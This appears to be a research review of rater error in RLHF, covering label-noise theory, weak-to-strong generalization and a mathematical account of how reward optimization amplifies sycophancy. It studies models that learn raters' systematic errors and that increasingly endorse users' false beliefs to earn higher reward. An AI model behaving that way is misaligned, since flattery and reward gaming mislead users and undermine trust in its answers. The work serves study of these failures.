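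Some raters use AI without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers rely on language models when writing, and a survey in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, admitted using them for open-ended questions. These figures concern writing, and raters who only pick one of two answers may have less reason to ask an AI. Raters who consult the same model will tend to share its mistakes.

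### A proposal about raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under sustained strain from stressful work may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support and are slow to move on to practical advice. They present no data from raters, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who sometimes work for the same contractors under similar conditions.

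Strain that biases some raters would also bias the combined ratings. If a fraction $f$ of ratings come from raters under strain, and the strain changes their probability of choosing a given answer by $\delta$, the overall probability changes by $f\delta$. If 20 percent of ratings are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Hiring more people to work under the same conditions would not remove this three-point shift.

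Shared conditions would also make the raters less independent. For example, if 1,000 raters were in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the ratings of people in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for preference ratings.

The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional support grows with her total exposure to distressing material. Testing this would require companies' records of who rated what and when, and an analysis that separates the effect of exposure from that of changes in the tasks. Researchers could also experimentally compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, although deliberately distressing people would need ethical review.

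Outsiders can look only for indirect signs that strained raters have affected a model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to send 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, taken from successive stages of its training. There would be 50 prompts each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Software would measure how early and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. Stronger validation on distressing prompts alone would fit the hypothesis that rater strain influenced training, while a uniform increase would suggest that training had favored a warmer tone. But a developer could also have deliberately made a model especially supportive on distressing topics. The pilot therefore tests the measuring method and cannot establish that strained raters caused any change.

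### When is a different answer an error?

Replacing crowdworkers with experts can change the verdict, even when the raters within each group agree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of those pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

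Despite these differences, both groups' labels ranked the six models in the same order on average. A reward model would still be exposed to the differences, because it learns from individual comparisons. But it is hard to treat the experts' labels as correct and the crowd's departures from them as errors, because the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of pairs across the whole dataset.

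Whether a differing answer is an error depends partly on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. If raters extend the designers' judgment, a rater errs by departing from what the designers would have chosen. If raters provide evidence about some fact, such as what most users find helpful, a rater errs by getting that fact wrong. If raters have the authority to decide how a model should behave, a considered choice can hardly be an error, though a misreading or a misclick still can.

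The paper classifies the hh-rlhf dataset as evidence. The dataset's creators let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select workers who agreed with one another. Other developers have selected for agreement, which makes more sense if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment.

Even with such loose instructions, some labels are plainly wrong. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the hh-rlhf labels with the choices of eight high-scoring reward models. In 7 percent of cases, none of the eight models agreed with the human label, and in another 19 percent only one to three did. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

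Reward models can share errors, so three people re-examined 160 of the comparisons and explained their choices. Unlike the original raters, they could also answer that both replies were good or both bad. The team attributed to simple mislabeling 64 percent of the labels that conflicted with all eight reward models and most of the new annotators. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, the figure was only 2 percent, and most cases involved subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for what counts as good enough. The samples are small, but they suggest that labels that conflict with most other judgments are often mistakes, while disagreement among annotators usually has another cause.

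### Ratings without a stable preference

People sometimes answer a question without having a view. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that a person asked the same political question months apart may give almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to raters and distinguish four types of response. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and each shows how one person scored the same reply on different occasions.

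| Type | What lies behind the response | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether a celebrity is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
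| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task or of the rater's attention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes, which may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing that leaders of insurrections can't be good people: 63 and 85 | Use it for training, with methods that can represent several views |

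The researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 cases, or 20 percent. Of those 136, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and reply. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

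The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on a judgment about content. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives raters little to have a preference about, while an unstable score for a political reply usually counts as a constructed preference. The reported finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definitions.

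For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues had 100 people rate how harmful prompts were. They tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. Ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of 281 observations, but differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

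Consistency checks would still miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developers meant "informative".

### Could removing inconsistent raters add a bias?

Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency pushes the combined verdict in one direction rather than adding harmless noise.

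Keeping only the consistent raters does not necessarily make harm ratings more accurate. There are no correct ratings to compare them with, so the consistent raters could be too strict or the others too lenient. A person who treats every mention of a weapon as dangerous would be very consistent, so the filter may favor people who apply simple rules over people who weigh details.

The method of measuring inconsistency could also produce part of the pattern. A rater who gives every prompt 100 looks perfectly consistent, even though she has not distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ratings near the top of a scale have little room to vary, so if most prompts in a dataset seem fairly harmful, strict raters will tend to look consistent for this reason alone. Software also identified the similar prompts, and a rater who noticed a real difference between two of them might look inconsistent.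 Removing raters at random would flip some close majorities too, so the full 18.6 percent should not be attributed to removing unreliable judgments.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent raters probably does not exclude one recognizable group, though small effects remain possible. Filtering does, however, remove more lenient raters than strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting improves the reward models trained on the data. Until someone tests this, a developer who filters should report the verdicts with and without the excluded raters.

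### Disagreement over values

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists as an open question whether to treat disagreement between labelers as noise or signal. Many researchers object to calling disagreement error, because that treats one group's standard as the truth. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review earlier studies which found that people's beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic. Other work in their review found that language datasets align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. If a developer treats the majority label from a pool of labelers skewed this way as correct, differing views are counted as mistakes.

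Experts can also disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists with similar training used the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health prompts. Their reliability, where 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated, below a common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

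In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies, which emphasized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings erases real professional positions. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a reply 5 out of 5 because it keeps a distressed person talking, and another gives it 2 because it doesn't direct the person to emergency care. The average of 3.5 represents neither view, and a model trained on such averages may learn replies that neither psychiatrist would endorse.

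The study makes a good case that disagreement can be principled, but not that all of it was. The psychiatrists' average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and part of that gap could exist because some rate more harshly than others. When people explain their past ratings, they may also make them sound more principled than they were. Asking the psychiatrists to rate some replies again, without seeing their first scores, would help separate settled views from passing ones. Even a settled view can be mistaken if the question has a factual answer, such as whether a dose of medication is safe. How directive to be with a person in crisis depends partly on what prevents harm, which is a factual question, and partly on how much weight to give that person's autonomy.

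## Does a model trained on wrong labels learn the truth or the error?

A model can ignore many random errors in its labels because it learns what labelers usually say about similar items. For the same reason, it copies an error that labelers usually make on a kind of item it can recognize.

### Why random errors cancel

Suppose people label X-rays as "fracture" or "no fracture". Let $\eta(x)$ be the true chance that an image with features $x$ shows a fracture. A classifier makes the fewest mistakes by answering "fracture" whenever $\eta(x)$ exceeds one half.

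Now let every label flip with probability $\rho$. An image can get the label "fracture" in two ways: it shows a fracture and the label survived, or it shows none and the label flipped. Hence

$$P(\text{label is "fracture"} \mid x) = (1-\rho)\,\eta(x) + \rho\,(1-\eta(x)) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,\eta(x)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P(\text{label is "fracture"} \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\rho)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

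If $\rho$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\rho$ is positive, so the two sides have the same sign and the best decision is unchanged. With 30 percent of labels flipped, an image with a 90 percent true chance of showing a fracture has a 66 percent chance of being labeled "fracture", and an image with a 20 percent true chance has a 38 percent chance of getting that label. Both chances stay on the same side of 50 percent. Noise does slow learning, because telling 66 percent from 50 takes more labels than telling 90 from 50.

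Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied this kind of noise in 1988. In 2013 Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues analyzed labels that flip at different rates in the two categories. Unequal rates can change the best decision. If labelers miss 40 percent of fractures but never mark one that isn't there, an image with a 70 percent chance of showing a fracture is labeled as a fracture only 42 percent of the time. Natarajan and colleagues showed that a suitably weighted training objective still leads to the best classifier, but choosing the weights requires knowing the flip rates.

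The flip rate may also vary from item to item. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the best possible model for the noisy labels is also the best for the true labels if each item's flip rate is below one half and doesn't depend on the item's true category. Suppose that, under these conditions, a model disagrees with the noisy labels one percentage point more often than the best possible model does. Its true error is then at most 2.5 points above the minimum if no flip rate exceeds 30 percent, and at most 10 points above it if none exceeds 45 percent.

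These guarantees apply to a cutoff of one half. A hospital might instead want to flag every patient with more than a 10 percent chance of a fracture. Menon and colleagues' formula gives a matching cutoff for the noisy labels of 26 percent where 20 percent of labels flip, and 42 percent where 40 percent flip. Setting the right cutoffs therefore requires knowing how the flip rate varies. The guarantees also assume a sufficiently flexible model. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed in 2008 that even uniform noise can reduce some standard linear classifiers to little better than guessing.

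### Errors on a recognizable kind of item

Where the flip rate exceeds one half, $1-2\rho(x)$ is negative and the best fit to the labels gives the wrong answer. Suppose one clinic supplies 10 percent of the X-rays, all with a visible mark in the corner, and its staff misread the form and always swap the two labels. The table compares these swaps with random flips at the same overall rate, assuming unambiguous images and a flexible model with plenty of data.

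| | Random 10% of labels flipped | All of one clinic's labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the labels on the clinic's images | 90% | 0% |
| True accuracy of the trained model | 100% | 90% |
| True accuracy on the clinic's images | 100% | 0% |
| Agreement with new labels from the same source | 90% | 100% |

More images from the same clinics would not help. The case in the last row can also mislead developers, because a test that uses the same labelers gives the worse model the better score.

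A model switches abruptly from ignoring an error to copying it. If the clinic's staff swapped 40 percent of their labels at random, 4 percent of all labels would be wrong, and the model would still learn the right answer for every image. If they swapped 60 percent, 6 percent of all labels would be wrong, but the model would get all of the clinic's images wrong, which make up 10 percent of the total.

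To copy the error, the model must also be able to recognize the affected items. If someone cropped out the corner marks, and the clinic's X-rays otherwise looked like everyone else's, the model could not tell the swapped labels from random flips. It would learn the truth everywhere, much as GraphCast mostly ignored the late weather reports it could not predict.

Nobody can tell from the labels alone which situation applies. The clinic's labels would look the same if they were correct and its patients really did differ from patients elsewhere. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) proved that without further assumptions, the worst-case error is at least a constant proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. One such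 assumption is that the flip rate is below one half everywhere.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, separated the error that more data can remove from the error that it can't. For each item, they measured how decisively the noisy labels favor the right category, relative to how decisively the true probabilities do. This "relative signal strength" is zero wherever the most likely label is wrong. Suppose the strength exceeds $\kappa$ for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of items. With $K$ categories and $n$ noisy labels, the worst-case excess error of any learning method is at least about

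$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The second term shrinks as labels accumulate, but the first does not. In the X-ray example the first term is 5 percent, which is the error from guessing at random on the clinic's images. A method could achieve that only by knowing which images to distrust, and simply fitting the labels gives 10 percent.

### How many wrong labels can a network tolerate?

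With more than two categories, a model can learn the right label even when most labels are wrong, as long as the right label is more common than any single wrong one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each correctly labeled image, they added 100 with labels chosen at random. Only about 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, compared with 10.1 by chance, yet a convolutional network classified 91 percent of test digits correctly. A perceptron got about 40 percent right.

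The network needed more clean labels as the proportion of random labels rose. With 10 random labels for each clean one, it took 2,000 clean labels to reach 90 percent accuracy, and with 50 it took 10,000.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that were skewed toward particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label became almost as frequent as the right one. But in all these experiments, the noise depended only on which digit an image showed, not on how it was written. No recognizable style of handwriting had mostly wrong labels, so the experiments didn't test the kind of error in the swapped X-ray example.

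Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved, in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, that certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as data accumulate if errors are spread evenly over the wrong categories and the error rate is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of categories. With ten categories, almost 90 percent of labels can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues proved that an even spread is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible dataset. But if every item belongs unambiguously to one category, errors can be uneven as long as the right label remains the most common for each item.

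Human errors are not evenly spread, but on easy tasks they may be even enough for a model to learn the truth. Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten categories with labels from crowdworkers. Its noisiest version uses a wrong label whenever any of three people gave one, so 40 percent of the labels are wrong. They estimated that the most likely label was wrong for at most about 4 percent of images. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an image model that had learned without labels. The classifier reached 95.7 percent accuracy with the noisiest labels and 98.7 percent with labels that combined several people's answers.

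When they instead trained an entire network on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased, because a large network can memorize individual mistakes. Much of the tolerance therefore came from features learned without the wrong labels. The 4 percent figure is also an estimate, based on comparing a classifier trained on clean labels with one trained on noisy labels, and the labeling task was easy, since most people can tell a frog from a truck. There is less reason to expect such a low figure where people find the right answer hard to recognize.

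### The dispute over human raters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, expects that models can learn raters' errors. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he called them "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If he is right, the best predictor of what raters will say also predicts their mistakes, so a model that faithfully learns human feedback learns a distorted version of what people want. He added that perfectly maximizing raters' rewards would be lethal. That claim depends on both what an AI learns from the rewards and how strongly it optimizes them.

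Critics reply that a network can learn digits from 20 noisy labels for every correct one, as in experiments like those on MNIST, so they doubt that biased ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the right label was still the most common one in those experiments, which is not guaranteed with human raters. Most raters may share a popular misconception, or reward detailed citations they have no time to check. The critics point out that networks tolerate a mistake people make 30 percent of the time, even though such a mistake is also regular and easy to describe.

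The algebra supports both arguments under different assumptions. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that raters choose the wrong answer more often than not on some kind of item, that the model can recognize that kind, and that training fits the ratings closely. The critics' argument assumes that the right answer remains the most common one on every kind of item the model can recognize, or that something besides the ratings favors the truth.

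Evidence suggests that most rater errors occur on questions where the majority of raters are still right, but some occur where the majority is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that crowdworkers usually rejected persuasive falsehoods, but less reliably when these were hard to recognize. Errors that reverse the majority are therefore probably concentrated on questions that raters can't easily check.

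Reward models are also more vulnerable to bias than classifiers. A classifier outputs the most likely category, so a bias that doesn't change which category is most likely has no effect. A reward model outputs scores, and a small bias can shift all of them. Suppose raters' preference for length is worth 0.41 points, as in the earlier example, and a short answer is truly 0.3 points better than a long one. The raters will pick the long answer about 53 percent of the time, so the reward model will rank it first. A modest bias can therefore reverse close comparisons, even if it rarely reverses lopsided ones.

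Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, could support either side. The critics argue that it gives a model useful concepts before anyone rates its outputs, so the ratings only need to pick out the right ones. The defenders reply that the same text also teaches the model how people err, which makes raters' mistakes easier for it to predict. Experiments can test part of this disagreement by replacing the fallible human with a fallible model.

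### Strong students of weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and used it to label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. Because they had the correct answers, they could also train the larger model on those and compare:

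$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

A student scores 0 if it only imitates its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy. The student reached 64.2 percent accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels. It therefore recovered 42 percent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and 74.9 percent, a score of 0.42.

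Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but over 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which ChatGPT answers raters would prefer, the task most relevant to RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

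Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes in every setting. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers more frequently than the teachers were right, so the students must have repeated some errors. In the online debate about Yudkowsky's claim, a rough reading of their graphs was that the teacher is right on 60 percent of language questions and a mid-sized student repeats 70 percent of the teacher's mistakes. If the student also disagrees with the teacher on 10 percent of the questions the teacher gets right, it is wrong on 34 percent of all questions, including 28 percent where it repeats the teacher's mistake. Not all of these repeated mistakes are copied, because models trained on correct labels also tend to fail on the same hard questions.

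Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. This counts against the idea that more capable models automatically learn their supervisors' errors more thoroughly. But Burns and colleagues warn that the result may understate how many human errors future models will repeat. Their students had not been pretrained to imitate small language models, whereas language models are pretrained on enormous amounts of human writing, which may make human errors much easier for them to predict.

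When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the ChatGPT task and 15 more on language questions, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced copying. With the smallest teacher and largest student, it raised recovery on language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. In some other cases it helped less or did harm.

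A student can also learn to give wrong answers while its internal representation of the right ones improves. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear classifiers on their models' internal activity. The classifiers averaged 72 percent accuracy on the original models and 78 percent after the models had trained on the weak teachers' labels, which was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the students' own answers.

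### Errors that a student can and cannot imitate

To isolate the effect of the type of error, Burns and colleagues compared teachers of equal accuracy on a set of science questions. One teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and the student hardly improved on it. In another version, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were no more accurate than the teacher's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a teacher's predictable errors, the student averaged out the flips but kept the predictable errors, so it was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips.

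They also made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's label to the text of each question. Students then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with around 20 percent on the original tasks. Even with the confidence term, recovery fell from around 80 percent to about 5 percent. This case is extreme, but it most closely resembles a model that can predict exactly what its raters will say.

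Ordinary noise theory does not explain why a student model can improve on its teacher, because the teacher's errors are not random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a teacher model always gives the same item the same label, so its flip rate is 1 on every item it gets wrong. They argue that a student corrects a mistake when it can't fit it without making other errors. This happens if the mislabeled item has many correctly labeled neighbors and the student treats similar items alike.

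Lang and colleagues give the example of a teacher that labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. It would wrongly label "an incredible waste of money" as positive. A student that only counts words can copy the teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. A student that starts from a representation of whole sentences would represent the review as similar to other complaints, most of which are labeled correctly. In their experiments, such a student was more accurate than its teacher.

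*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out exactly how a teacher's error affects a class of linear students. Such a student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent, discards the rest, and adds an unavoidable error of its own. In the paper's example, teachers with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These figures would result if the unavoidable error were 2 and each teacher's error consisted of a part of 4 and a part of 1. The student's error would be 3 if it could represent only the smaller part, and 6 if it could represent only the larger. A developer who chose teachers by their accuracy could therefore end up with a less accurate student.

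More labels from the same teacher can make the student worse. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels should imitate them perfectly and so do no better than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes students with no more capacity than their teachers and finds that they can outperform those teachers at an intermediate number of labels. It also cites large experiments on language models in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's lead. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training too long on weak labels.

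Some theoretical results are more optimistic. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which a student's error falls at the best possible rate even though its teacher's error does not shrink with more data. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that training on a mixture of two biased sources will not generally converge on the truth. These papers assume different kinds of students and errors, so neither settles what will happen with human raters.

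A teacher's bias can also depend on which examples it learned from. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of a weak teacher that may distinguish cows from camels partly by the background, since cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts. In the paper's theoretical model, a student with enough teacher-labeled images always surpasses its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the images it labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to surpass its teacher even with unlimited images, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments on several image datasets agreed with the theory. When the difference was large, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped.

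A developer cannot always tell from the examples and the teacher's labels whether a student will improve on the teacher. Li and Cai constructed two worlds with the same inputs and the same teachers' labels but different true answers. A student trained on one of the teachers has a squared error 1 point higher than the teacher's in the first world and 3 points lower in the second. Even with unlimited unlabeled data, a developer could not determine which world was the real one and would need some correct labels.

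## When does optimizing against biased ratings make the bias larger?

The students in the previous section learned to reproduce labels. RLHF instead turns ratings into a score and trains the model toward whatever scores highest. If raters slightly favor some trait, the trained model may show it far more often than the original model did.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimizing against biased ratings makes the bias larger. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. Most of the mathematics applies to any other trait.

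### How optimization reweights answers

For a given prompt, the original or "base" model produces each possible answer $y$ with some probability, and the reward model gives that answer a score $r(y)$. RLHF looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that earn a high average reward without departing too far from the base model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{base})$$

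The KL divergence measures how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones, and is zero only if they are identical. The number $\beta$ is the optimization pressure. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\text{base}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\big]$$

Substituting this formula into the objective gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ maximizes the objective. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

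Now let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's rate after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting its original rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A]$, leaves a covariance:

$$\text{rate after} - \text{rate before} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

So the trait becomes more common exactly when the base model's answers that have it tend to get larger multipliers. If a fraction $p$ of base answers have the trait, the change equals

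$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers with the trait and $m_0$ is the average among the others. Under weak pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward.

### A small preference under rising pressure

Suppose 30 percent of the base model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and those answers get 0.5 more reward than they otherwise would. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap corresponds to raters who choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one 62 percent of the time.

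At $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is 1.65 for agreeing answers and 1 for the rest. The normalizer $Z$ is 0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7, or about 1.195, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.136. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ shows that the share of agreeing answers rises by 11 percentage points, from 30 to 41 percent. For any $\beta$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$.

| Optimization pressure ($\beta$) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Answers that agree |
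|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 10 | 148 | 98.5% |

The raters have the same 62 percent preference in every row. If the base answers had been evenly divided between agreeing and correcting, $\beta = 1$ would have produced agreement 62 percent of the time, matching the raters, and stronger optimization would have exaggerated their preference. The figures also hold if answers vary in other ways that affect reward, as long as that variation is the same among agreeing and correcting answers, because it then multiplies $m_1$ and $m_0$ by the same factor.

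A developer can apply similar pressure without further training. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model writes $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Let $U(y)$ be the share of base answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Shapira and colleagues show that the trait's rate changes by

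$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Only the ranking of the answers matters, not the size of the gaps between their scores. If agreement alone decided the ranking in the example, an agreeing answer would win whenever the sample contained one. That would happen 76 percent of the time with four samples ($1 - 0.7^4$) and 99.7 percent of the time with 16. In practice, other differences between answers also affect the ranking, so a half-point advantage would usually have a smaller effect.

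### How raters' choices create the reward gap

The comparisons that matter are "mixed pairs", in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, let $P$ be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log-odds:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters perfectly and data are unlimited, $B$ equals the gap in average reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. The sign of $B$ then determines whether weak optimization makes sycophancy more or less common.

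The average log-odds can differ in sign from a simple count of wins, and it reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimization is weak. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers beat corrections 62 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent are so bad that they win once in a thousand comparisons. Agreeing answers still win 56 percent of the time overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about −0.24, so very weak optimization would make agreement slightly rarer. At $\beta = 1$, training would almost eliminate the terrible answers, while the ordinary agreeing answers would keep their log-odds advantage of 0.5, so agreement would rise from 30 to 39 percent.

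Real raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose the fitted model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The reward gap is then at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the average error is 2 percentage points and the probabilities are between 10 and 90 percent, the subtracted term is 0.22, so a bias of 0.5 would still guarantee a positive gap.

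The theory doesn't explain why raters would favor agreement, though Sharma and colleagues found evidence that they do. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like supportive answers or may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important reason, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this. Chatbot Arena users, who write their own prompts, favored agreement with invalid moral claims more than raters in the other two datasets described earlier did, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

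### How often does a reward model favor a false belief?

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such reward gaps are by adding a user's opinion to factual questions, such as a wrong answer followed by "but I'm really not sure", or an unfounded challenge to a correct answer. They collected 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half, and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, answers that agreed with the user received the higher average reward. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

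On most prompts, then, the reward favored correction. The 30 to 40 percent figure may also partly reflect style. The instructions for agreement told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers sound more confident, and the experiment did not control for length or tone. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

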